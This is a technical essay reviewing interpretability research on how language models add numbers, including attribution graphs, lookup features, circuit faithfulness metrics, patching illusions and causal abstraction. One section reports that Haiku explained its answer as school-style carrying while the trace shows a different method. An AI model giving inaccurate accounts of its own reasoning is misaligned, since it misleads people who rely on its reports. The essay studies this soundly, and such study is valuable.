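Fixing the attention weights makes everything that happens between two features additive. The effect of a feature s on a later feature t is then a simple product:

contribution of s to t = value of s × weight from s to t

All the contributions to t add up exactly to its input before the threshold is applied. An attribution graph shows the active features as nodes and the contributions as arrows. It also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the most likely answers and the errors. Arrows lead out of error nodes but never into them, because the method cannot explain where the errors come from.

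Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the answer along all possible paths. They take the absolute size of every arrow, scale the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The entries of A² then measure influence along paths of two arrows, those of A³ along paths of three, and so on. The total is

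B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically removes nine tenths of them, at the cost of about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes may still remain. The researchers sort these into groups by hand and name the groups, so the published diagram of 36 + 59 is a simplified drawing of a pruned graph.

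### Reading the features

For most tasks, researchers have to guess what a feature responds to by reading passages of text in which it is active, but for sums they can check every case. Ameisen and colleagues recorded each feature's value at the "=" token for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the values on a square, as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. In these operand plots, a feature that depends on the size of one number appears as a horizontal or vertical band, one that depends on the sum forms diagonals, and one that depends on both last digits forms a regular grid of points.

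The plots exposed several wrong labels. From passages of text alone, the team had thought one feature meant that the sum ends in 5. The plot showed that it fires only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so it does not fire for 7 + 8, whose sum also ends in 5.

### Two paths to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, one group of features estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit. This table gives some of the main features on each path:

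| Stage | Size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One of the numbers | It is near 57 | It ends in 9 |
| Both numbers together | One near 36 plus one near 60 | One ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 |
| The sum | It is near 92 | It ends in 5 |

The researchers chose the labels by hand, and the sizes in them are approximate, which is why a number near 36 and one near 60 can lead to a sum near 92. The table omits a path of medium precision. Near the end, the paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, which raise the logit of the answer.

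This procedure has no carrying step. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next closest, 85, is 7 away. As long as the estimate is within 4 of the true sum, the last digit is enough to determine the exact answer. If the size path had arrived at 89, then 85 would have been closer than 95. The graph for this one sum does not show how the model keeps its estimate accurate enough for all the others. A separate estimate of the size could also supply the ten that the digit groups of Baeumel and colleagues leave out, though nobody has shown that Llama3-8B works this way.

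### The lookup step

The features in the middle row of the table are what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features. They give a neat argument for why the model needs something like them. Suppose that a feature reads the two numbers directly. Before the threshold, its input is one quantity that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second:

f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b)

It follows that

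f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four terms. If the feature fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then at least one of the inputs on the right must also be high enough to make it fire. A feature meant to detect a sum of 5 would therefore also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model cannot recognise a sum in one step, so it first has to recognise particular combinations.

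Later features can then collect the combinations that lead to the same result. When Ameisen and colleagues looked at the transcoder's weights instead of a single prompt, they found that features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other such pairs. This partly fills the main gap in the bag-of-heuristics account, which identifies many neurons that respond to the answer but doesn't explain what makes them fire. On this view, the last digit comes from a memorised table of one-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a "Graph of Heuristics". They consider it compatible with the helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark, although some features, such as the one for sums that begin with 9, can't be described simply as waves.

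The argument applies to any unit that adds its inputs before applying a threshold. According to Ameisen and colleagues, that includes both Haiku's neurons and the transcoder's features. The argument does not apply to gated neurons like Llama's, which multiply two weighted sums. A transcoder of this type would still need lookup features for Llama, even if Llama did not use them, so finding them in a transcoder does not by itself show that a model has them.

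### Testing the paths in Haiku itself

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues went into Haiku itself, set each feature in a group to the negative of its normal value, and observed the effects on the other groups and the answer.

| Group reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Number ends in 6 | The last-digit path weakens and the size path stays mostly intact; the model answers 98 |
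| Number ends in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The size path weakens and the last-digit path is unaffected |
| Lookup for 6 and 9 | The probability spreads over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | The probability spreads over a wider range |

The 98 could be explained by 9 + 9 = 18, which ends in 8. By the same logic, though, reversing the features for 9 should have left 6 + 6 = 12 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the digits. The graph does predict that damage to the last-digit path will spoil the last digit and leave the size about right, and both 98 and 91 fit that.

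The effects on other features are weaker evidence than they appear. With attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next one follows almost automatically from how the researchers build the graph and carry out the change, so we learn little when reversing "ends in 6" weakens the lookup feature it feeds. Effects several steps later and changes in the answer are more informative because they could have turned out differently. Lindsey and colleagues regard the answer as the most important check.

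The strength of the changes is another reason for caution. A feature's activation is never negative in normal operation, so reversing it puts the model into a state that no prompt would produce. Ameisen and colleagues say they often had to reverse features because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. They suspect their features capture only part of the mechanisms. They also tried several ranges of layers for each change and used the one with the largest effect. The tests support the division into two paths, but they are too coarse to confirm the individual arrows.

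### The same lookup in texts without a sum

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in passages with no explicit addition problem. One was a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements. Each measurement lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and one started at minute 6, so the model had to predict an end at minute 45. Another was a table in which the monthly cost rose by roughly 9,000 a row, from 26,880 to 35,820.

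The most surprising passage was a list of scientific references. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature was active just before the year, 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication. The last two digits again come from 36 + 59, but neither 1959 nor any instruction to add appears in the text. The graph for this citation contained five features that the team recognised from ordinary sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

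To test whether the lookup feature matters here, the researchers replaced it with the one for two numbers ending in 9. The prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses the lookup to find the last digit. This is better evidence than the 98 in the plain sum, because they inserted a particular alternative and got the last digit it should produce.

The model can also use a result without writing it down. It correctly completed the Python expression "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but they also combined with features that recognise the type of expression to activate features that treat 9 as an intermediate result.

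These examples make it unlikely that the lookup feature is a memorised response to the format "a+b=". They also show that much of the task lies outside the trace. Before the lookup can help with a citation, the model has to identify the journal, retrieve its founding year and bring the right two numbers together. Lindsey and colleagues leave the question of how it does this in so many kinds of text to future work.

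### Haiku's own account of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it got the answer. Haiku replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). When they traced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as in the plain sum, including a rough estimate of the sum's size in place of the carry used in the school method.

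Haiku's reply correctly says that it combines the 6 with the 9. The rest of the reply describes the school method of carrying, which the graph does not show. The graph is incomplete, so Haiku may also carry somewhere the transcoder misses. But the school method does not use features such as "a number near 36 plus one near 60", and reversing the features for rough size disturbed the calculation.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to learn to calculate without such a guide. Training on "36+59=" strengthens whatever makes 95 more likely, whether or not it resembles a method that anyone teaches. When the text is instead an answer to a question about how to add, training makes the model more likely to write what people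 write, and people describe carrying the 1. Training never compares the explanation with the calculation, so the two can easily differ.

This is an inference from how training works. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku produced the answer, but not how it produced the explanation. Still, the example shows that a fluent and mathematically correct explanation can misdescribe the calculation behind an answer.

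### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even there they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Addition was unusually favourable because the operand plots let them check every feature on every sum.

Error nodes account for some of what is missing. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features linked to the model's refusal but could not trace them back to the request.

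The graphs also don't explain why the attention heads select the tokens 36 and 59, only what information moves from them to the "=" token. This omission may matter little for a short sum, but in another task it can hide the step that most needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model had picked out 1945.

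The local replacement model may also reach the same values as the original model by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the 18-layer model and its replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. The transcoder can also skip steps that the model takes, because a feature can write to all later layers. For a prompt about Copenhagen, a version without these cross-layer connections showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version had features only in the first layer. Haiku may therefore use more stages to compute 36 + 59 than the few shown in the graph.

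The trace is strongest on the third of the four levels of explanation, because it proposes a procedure with explicit intermediate steps. It is weaker on the fourth, because the weights it describes mostly belong to the transcoder, and nobody has shown which of Haiku's own neurons look up the result for 6 and 9.

Each graph takes a lot of work. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. Anthropic puts the effort at a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. Someone also has to train the transcoder first. For an open model with 9 billion weights, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

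### A test on a known mechanism

Outside researchers cannot repeat the trace of Haiku, because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. They can draw the same kind of graph for open models, for example with *circuit-tracer*, a free tool that works with any model that already has transcoders. They can also test the method on a mechanism already worked out by other means. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports mixed results from such a test on GPT-2 Small.

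The task was to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a two-digit number greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons in GPT-2 Small that raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, drew the attribution graph for this one prompt and picked out the most influential features. It then measured how each one affects every possible end year for every possible start year.

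Some features clearly related to larger numbers, and the method found them without the laborious experiments of the original study. But they were less tidy than the neurons. The feature with the most influence on the answer 18 is active in ordinary text just before later years, as expected, but its effect on the logits hardly depends on the start year. It strongly favours end years above 60, so it would support 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature affects the answer only when the start year is 11. A third, which ranked 14th of 137 in influence, favours small numbers and so works against the right answer. A fourth favours even end years after odd start years, and is also active in phrases such as "pros and cons".

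Goodfire concludes that the method finds relevant structure, but cannot explain why the features' behaviour in text and their effects on the logits disagree. One possible reason is that the measurement treats each feature in isolation, although features act together. Another is that the measurement comes from work on ordinary transformers and may not carry over to a transcoder whose features write to several layers. Goodfire adds that selecting features on many prompts instead of one might have removed some of the irrelevant ones. GPT-2 Small is also a much weaker model than Haiku, so its features may be messier for that reason alone. But Goodfire could recognise the oddities because it had an earlier account of the mechanism to compare them with. No such account exists for 36 + 59 in Haiku, so a misleading feature in the graph would be much harder to notice.

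## Whether causal experiments can single out one explanation

The two main studies of how language models add both include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that these models use the Clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use no single algorithm, and considered wave-like features only part of a more complex mechanism. Both teams tested their accounts by intervening in the models, and the results supported both accounts. The accounts may be compatible, or the tests may be too weak to distinguish between them.

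### One neuron, two descriptions

Both accounts can be true of the same neuron. Take an invented neuron that reads the answer n from the circles of periods 10, 5 and 2, with these weights:

g(n) = [1 + 2 cos(2π(n − 5)/10) + 2 cos(2π(n − 5)/5) + cos(2π(n − 5)/2)] / 10

All three waves peak at 5 and repeat after ten numbers, so g depends only on the last digit:

| Last digit of n | 5 | 4 or 6 | 3 or 7 | 2 or 8 | 1 or 9 | 0 |
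|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(n) | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

If the neuron subtracts 0.3 and turns negative results into 0, its value is 0.3 for 95 and every other number ending in 5, and 0 for all other numbers. Someone who measures the neuron before this threshold finds a sum of three waves, while someone who measures it afterward finds the rule "the answer ends in 5".

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their waves to the inputs of GPT-J's neurons, whereas Nikankin and colleagues mapped the neurons' values after the threshold-like step. The translation also works in the other direction. If ten neurons each respond to a different last digit, and each writes a vector pointing to that digit's angle, their outputs together form a circle.

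Neuron 12439 in layer 24 of Llama3-8B fires for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68. A single threshold on a weighted sum of helix terms can't separate this band from all the other answers up to 300. The helix's four circles repeat every 100 numbers, so they add the same amount to the scores of 65, 165 and 265. The line adds an amount that rises or falls steadily with the answer, so 165 can never score higher than both of the others. The neuron must use something else, perhaps slower waves like the one with a period of 520 in GPT-2 XL, or the multiplication inside Llama's gated neurons.

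### What would separate the waves from the rules

A procedure that works on waves should work for any number that the model represents as waves, whereas memorised rules should fail wherever the model has learned too few of them. GPT-J did far worse on additions with numbers up to 300 than on those with numbers below 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the main direction in which GPT-J's number codes vary has a sharp break at 100, and took this to mean that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Both accounts can therefore explain the drop, since the model may lack rules for larger numbers or its waves may be less accurate there. Repeating the helix experiments on three-digit numbers would help to decide between these explanations.

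Both studies tested only numbers that fit in one token, all of which are common in ordinary text. They therefore don't show how the models behave on numbers that are rare or absent in their training data, where the two accounts should differ most.

GPT-J's tendency to be off by ten doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. The wave account predicts it because 85 and 95 match on three of the four circles. A vote among rules also predicts it, because 85 and 95 have the same last digit, leave the same remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10, and fall into many of the same ranges.

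The two explanations' predictions differ only in detail. With four equally weighted cosines, an answer that is 10 too high scores the same as one that is 10 too low, whatever the right answer is. A rule based on a range can score them differently near the range's edges. The rule for 150 to 180 supports 168 but not 188, so it favours an error of −10 when the right answer is 178. When the right answer is 152, it favours an error of +10. We could check whether a model's errors change direction near such edges. But if many ranges overlap, the edges average out, and the rules' combined vote becomes a smooth curve that looks just like a wave.

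Ablation could show whether a model uses the same parts for different sums. Nikankin and colleagues found that removing the neurons for one rule damaged the sums that rule covers more than other sums, as we would expect if the rules were separate. But selective damage is also compatible with an algorithm, because the Pizza networks follow a formula even though each of their neurons fires for only half of all angles. Better evidence for shared parts comes from Llama3.1-8B, where Feucht and colleagues found two neurons of period 2. Removing both made the model confuse odd and even answers in general.

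A fairer comparison would test both explanations on the same neurons in the same model. Researchers would replace the neurons' values first with fitted waves and then with idealised rules, and count how many sums the model still solves each time. Kantamneni and Tegmark have done this with fitted waves in GPT-J, but the test with idealised rules is missing.

### One circuit with many scores

The result of even a perfect comparison of this kind would depend on how researchers measure performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed how much this can matter in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, which reexamined the most studied circuit in any language model.

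Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found a circuit, a set of attention heads, that seemed to account for it. They measured how much the logit of the right name exceeds that of the other name, and 87 per cent of this difference remained when they ablated everything outside the circuit.

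Miller and colleagues varied the method:

- Ablating the connections between components, instead of whole components, raised the score substantially.
- Replacing values with those from another prompt, instead of an average, lowered it.
- Ablating at every token, instead of only at the tokens that the definition of the circuit specifies, consistently lowered the score.

The last of these choices arises because Wang and colleagues specified both which heads belong to the circuit and at which words each head acts. Testing connections at exactly those words comes closest to what they claimed, but it gives a typical score well above 100 per cent, which means the circuit's output favours the right name more strongly than the full model's does. Other combinations of choices give scores below 0.

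The score also depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose, with invented figures, that the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 150 per cent, which average 112.5 per cent. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, so the average can be good even if the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many prompts.

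Miller and colleagues then studied tiny transformers whose weights were compiled from known programs instead of learned in training. One computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. A connection in this model carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every text of the same length. Setting the connection to zero removes that information and breaks the program, but replacing its value with the one from another text of the same length changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under the first kind of ablation but not under the second. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss the correct circuit, but they all found it perfectly once researchers defined "correct" using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

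The same applies to arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues replaced values inside the model with their averages over arithmetic prompts. These averages keep what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a number should come next, so the resulting circuit leaves out whatever makes the model answer with a number at all. A circuit found by setting values to zero might include it, but the two circuits would not contradict each other, because they explain different things.

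### Patching that opens a new route

A more serious problem is that an intervention can produce the expected answer by a route that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three hidden units that simply copies its input x:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

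The third unit contains x and passes it to the output. The first also contains x but has no effect on the output. The second is called dormant because it would affect the output if it were not always 0.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. Patching the third unit changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. We can instead patch along the direction that combines the first and second units equally. The two runs differ along this direction because their first units differ. The patch spreads that difference over both units, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, since 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Judging by the output alone, we would conclude that this direction also carries the signal, although the second unit is never active in normal use.

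Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, again with the two names. They used distributed alignment search, the method that later studies applied to sums in Llama and Gemma, to find one direction in the MLP of layer 8 that seems to carry the order of the names. Earlier work had found no significant role for this layer. These were the effects of patching, measured by how much it reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name:

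| What they patched | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the layer's output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that cannot | 0% |

Replacing one direction had a far larger effect than replacing the entire layer, which slightly strengthened the right answer. The useful part of the direction did little by itself and the useless part did nothing, so the effect came mostly from combining them, as in the network of three units. Many such combinations are possible because the layer's 3,072 neuron values feed into a stream of only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect.

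Several of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied the same check to the third unit of the small network, which carries the signal. They split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part that cannot affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that can, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with the second part alone gave 1.8 instead of 5, so by this standard the true explanation would also be an illusion.

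The 1.8 depends on using the second part at its reduced length. If we scale it to length 1, as the definition of patching along a direction requires, the output is 5. The dormant route also gives 5, because both directions have the same useful part. Either way, the check can't distinguish the true route from the false one in this network. Makelov and colleagues had said that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions, but they argued that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

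Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. The patch in GPT-2's MLP made the model choose the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and they see this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a task often depends on several components, so one that shifts the logits by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer. This seems reasonable for a component that actually takes part in the task, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole layer had the opposite effect.

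*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses that comparison as a general warning sign. It notes that even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine had a larger effect than patching the whole stream (140.7 against 123.6 per cent). A direction trained to change the answer may have more influence than the model's own values at that place.

The helix is less exposed to this problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the model's values without training it to change the answer, and for addition it had a smaller effect than the real stream. The directions that Feucht and colleagues and Juan and colleagues found by training need more caution. However, both teams searched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think such false routes are less likely. *Position* (2026) calls on researchers to state the assumptions behind causal claims, and lists the absence of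 dormant routes as one that activation patching needs.

### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

The problems described so far come from particular methods. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether perfect results on the usual tests would leave only one explanation. They chose networks small enough that they could try every possibility.

Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either.

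In the first of two searches, the researchers ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the 85 parts, or circuits, that still computed XOR without error. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that every gate's value followed correctly from the gates before it. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

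The second search started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. It relied on causal abstraction, a formal account of when an algorithm describes a network. A map links each intermediate step of the algorithm to some part of the network. If the description is right, changing a step in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network should lead to the same answer.

Suppose the proposed algorithm for addition adds the last digits and the tens separately, then combines the results. For 36 + 59, the last digits give 15 and the tens give 80. For 21 + 17, the last digits give 8. If we replace the 15 with this 8, the algorithm gives 88. We would then copy the values that supposedly hold the 8 from the model's run on 21 + 17 into its run on 36 + 59 and check whether the model also gives 88. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the model's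 answer matches the algorithm's.

Méloux and colleagues tested two of the 56 XOR algorithms they had listed. Both achieved 100 per cent accuracy, in 159 different places or arrangements within the same six neurons, so the test could not single out either the algorithm or its location.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid explanation in the second search, and none did in the first. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

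These counts need careful interpretation because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. If a network contains spare neurons, many of its parts really can do the job alone, so finding several of them is not a failure to understand the network. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so a correct output is weak evidence of how the network produced it. An explanation of addition has to fit 10,000 sums, which should rule out far more candidates.

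They also tested one network on a richer task, telling handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' output perfectly. Here too, the count was possible because the layers were small, and it doesn't show how many different algorithms the circuits follow.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines this question in real language models and reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. If the same holds for addition, Llama3.1-8B, which gets 98 per cent of small additions right, should be more likely than GPT-J to have a unique mechanism.

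### A map that does the work itself

The map between network and algorithm causes a further problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, causal abstraction rules out almost nothing. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never lead to the same values.
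3. In every layer, some set of values leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm that solves the task passes the swap test perfectly in any such network, as long as the swapped values come from runs on real inputs.

The reason is roughly that the map can carry out the algorithm itself, while the network only supplies the input and outputs the result. Under the second assumption, the values in any layer identify the input, so a complicated enough map can recover "36 + 59" from them and work out what the algorithm would have computed by that point. Under the third assumption, whenever a swap should lead to 88, there are values that make the network answer 88, and the map can translate the swap into those values. We could therefore appear to find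 the school method with carrying in a model that adds on circles, or the reverse.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different kinds. One experiment used a small network that receives four items and must decide whether the first pair and the last pair are both matching or both mismatched. With linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the space of values, the obvious algorithm was much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched the network almost perfectly in every layer. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps achieved a match of more than 80 per cent.

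They repeated the test on the two-names task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million weights. The largest model starts to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer non-linear map achieved almost perfect accuracy throughout the model's training, including before the first step. The match was perfect for untrained models of every other size. So the test can indicate that an algorithm is present in a model that cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, whose fifth assumption doesn't hold for such a model.

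For one proposed algorithm for the matching task, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. This algorithm copies the first item and does everything else in one step, and Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for it. Accuracy on the two-names task was also low when the test sentences used different names from those used to train the map, because the map had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to read the model.

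### Ways to narrow the choice

This failure on new names suggests that an explanation should make correct predictions for inputs that played no part in finding it and that differ from the old ones in a way that matters. New sentences with familiar names were too easy a test. For addition, a serious test would fit a map on some numbers, then swap values between sums that contain only other numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix passed a version of this test when it worked for the 20 per cent of numbers they had left out.

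Another remedy is to allow only simple maps. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps tracked the model's progress during training much more closely than non-linear ones, and came close to a perfect match only after training was complete. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the restriction. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may learn part of the task.

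The restriction suits arithmetic fairly well. A linear map can pick out both coordinates of a number's position on a circle, because each coordinate has its own direction in the stream, even though the position is not a linear function of the number. Feucht et al. and Juan et al. used linear maps in this way. The theorem therefore doesn't undermine their results, but it shows that they rest on an assumption about how models store information.

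We could also accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If we want an explanation in order to predict or change a model's behaviour, several may work equally well. Wu and colleagues take a similar view of the three-unit network, which can be read as copying its input in more than one way.

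It is easiest to accept more than one explanation of a computation when they describe different levels, such as one that describes a neuron's input as a wave and another that describes its output as a rule. It is harder when they contradict each other about the same step. The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of two numbers and the Pizza algorithm averages them, so a part of a network that does only one of these can't also be doing only the other. Both give the right sum, but Pizza should produce a weak signal for numbers on opposite sides of a circle, which let Zhong and colleagues tell the two apart.

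In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) propose a way to score explanations without asking whether they are unique. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers turn an explanation into a program that computes a proven minimum for the model's accuracy from its weights. A good explanation allows a short computation and a high guaranteed accuracy. Running the model on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding of how the model works, and the amount of computation rises quickly with the number of inputs.

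Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Checking every possible input of four numbers from 0 to 63, for instance, takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. An explanation of how the model compares numbers lets a proof cover many of these cases at once. They found that more understanding led to shorter proofs, and that the accuracy a proof guaranteed could be used to grade the explanation.

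In principle, researchers could settle whether waves or rules describe a model better by writing one proof from each account, equal in length, and comparing the guarantees. This method would also allow for partial success. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes causal abstraction for lacking this, since it counts an algorithm as either matching a network or not.

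Such proofs are not yet practical for language models. Gross and colleagues studied transformers with one layer and no MLP. Every explanation leaves small parts of the weights unaccounted for, and a proof has to assume that the resulting errors all push the output away from the right answer, although in reality they largely cancel. These assumed errors accumulate from step to step. Yip and colleagues had the same problem with a single MLP layer, where the bound they could prove was far above the real error. In a model with 32 layers, a proof of this kind would probably guarantee nothing. The method also ranks explanations but doesn't necessarily single one out, since two very different ones could receive the same score.

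### Missing data or a limit in principle

Most of the present disagreement about how language models add seems to come from missing data. The two main studies used different ranges of numbers and measured neurons at different points. The wave account has no formula for the step that turns two helices into one, and the rule account has no working replacement for the neurons it labels. Without these pieces, the accounts rarely predict different answers to the same sum, so experiments on those answers cannot distinguish between them. Researchers could fill many of these gaps with open models and the 10,000 sums they already use.

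The results on small networks give us reason to expect some ambiguity even then. A model with spare neurons may have several groups of neurons that can each produce the answer, and which group we call the circuit will depend on the ablation we use. But an explanation of the XOR networks has to fit very little behaviour, and the theorem of Sutter and colleagues allows the map to be arbitrarily complicated. Neither condition holds for a linear map tested on thousands of sums it was not fitted to.

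No amount of data would settle the whole dispute. Suppose hundreds of neurons, each following its own slightly irregular rule, together compute the angle of the sum to within a few degrees. Kantamneni and Tegmark could fairly describe this as a noisy Clock algorithm, and Nikankin and colleagues as a bag of heuristics, even though they would agree on what every neuron does and which sums the model gets wrong.

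## Whether the network is entangled or has been misread

Both sides of the dispute over waves and rules assume that researchers can say what a neuron does. Many doubt that they can, because neurons often respond to several things with no obvious connection. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google released in 2014, one neuron fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it when explaining why neurons are a poor unit for people to study. Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the neuron famous, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026) that the field had misread it and most others like it.

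### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But a network could also store two features in two neurons along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons would then respond to both features, but the network could still read each feature exactly because the directions are orthogonal.

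With a third feature, overlap is unavoidable. Elhage and colleagues studied such cases in 2022 with tiny networks, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Suppose that a network has to store three unrelated features in two neurons. Feature A means that a number ends in 6, B that the text is in French, and C that a bracket is open. The best arrangement is to space their directions 120° apart:

A = (1, 0)

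B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network reads a feature back by multiplying the two stored values by the feature's own two numbers and adding the results. An active feature gives a reading of 1 for itself and cos 120° = −0.5 for each of the others.

| Active features | Stored values | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
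| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold that turns negative values into 0 removes the disturbance when only A is active. It doesn't correct the error when A and B are both active, because each then has a value of 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the result is the same as when none are active.

This is still worthwhile if the features are rare. If each is active in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, about 3 per cent of inputs contain exactly one of them and only 0.03 per cent contain two or more. Storing the third feature causes errors only on that 0.03 per cent. If each feature were active half the time, half of all inputs would contain at least two, and the network would probably do better to store only two features.

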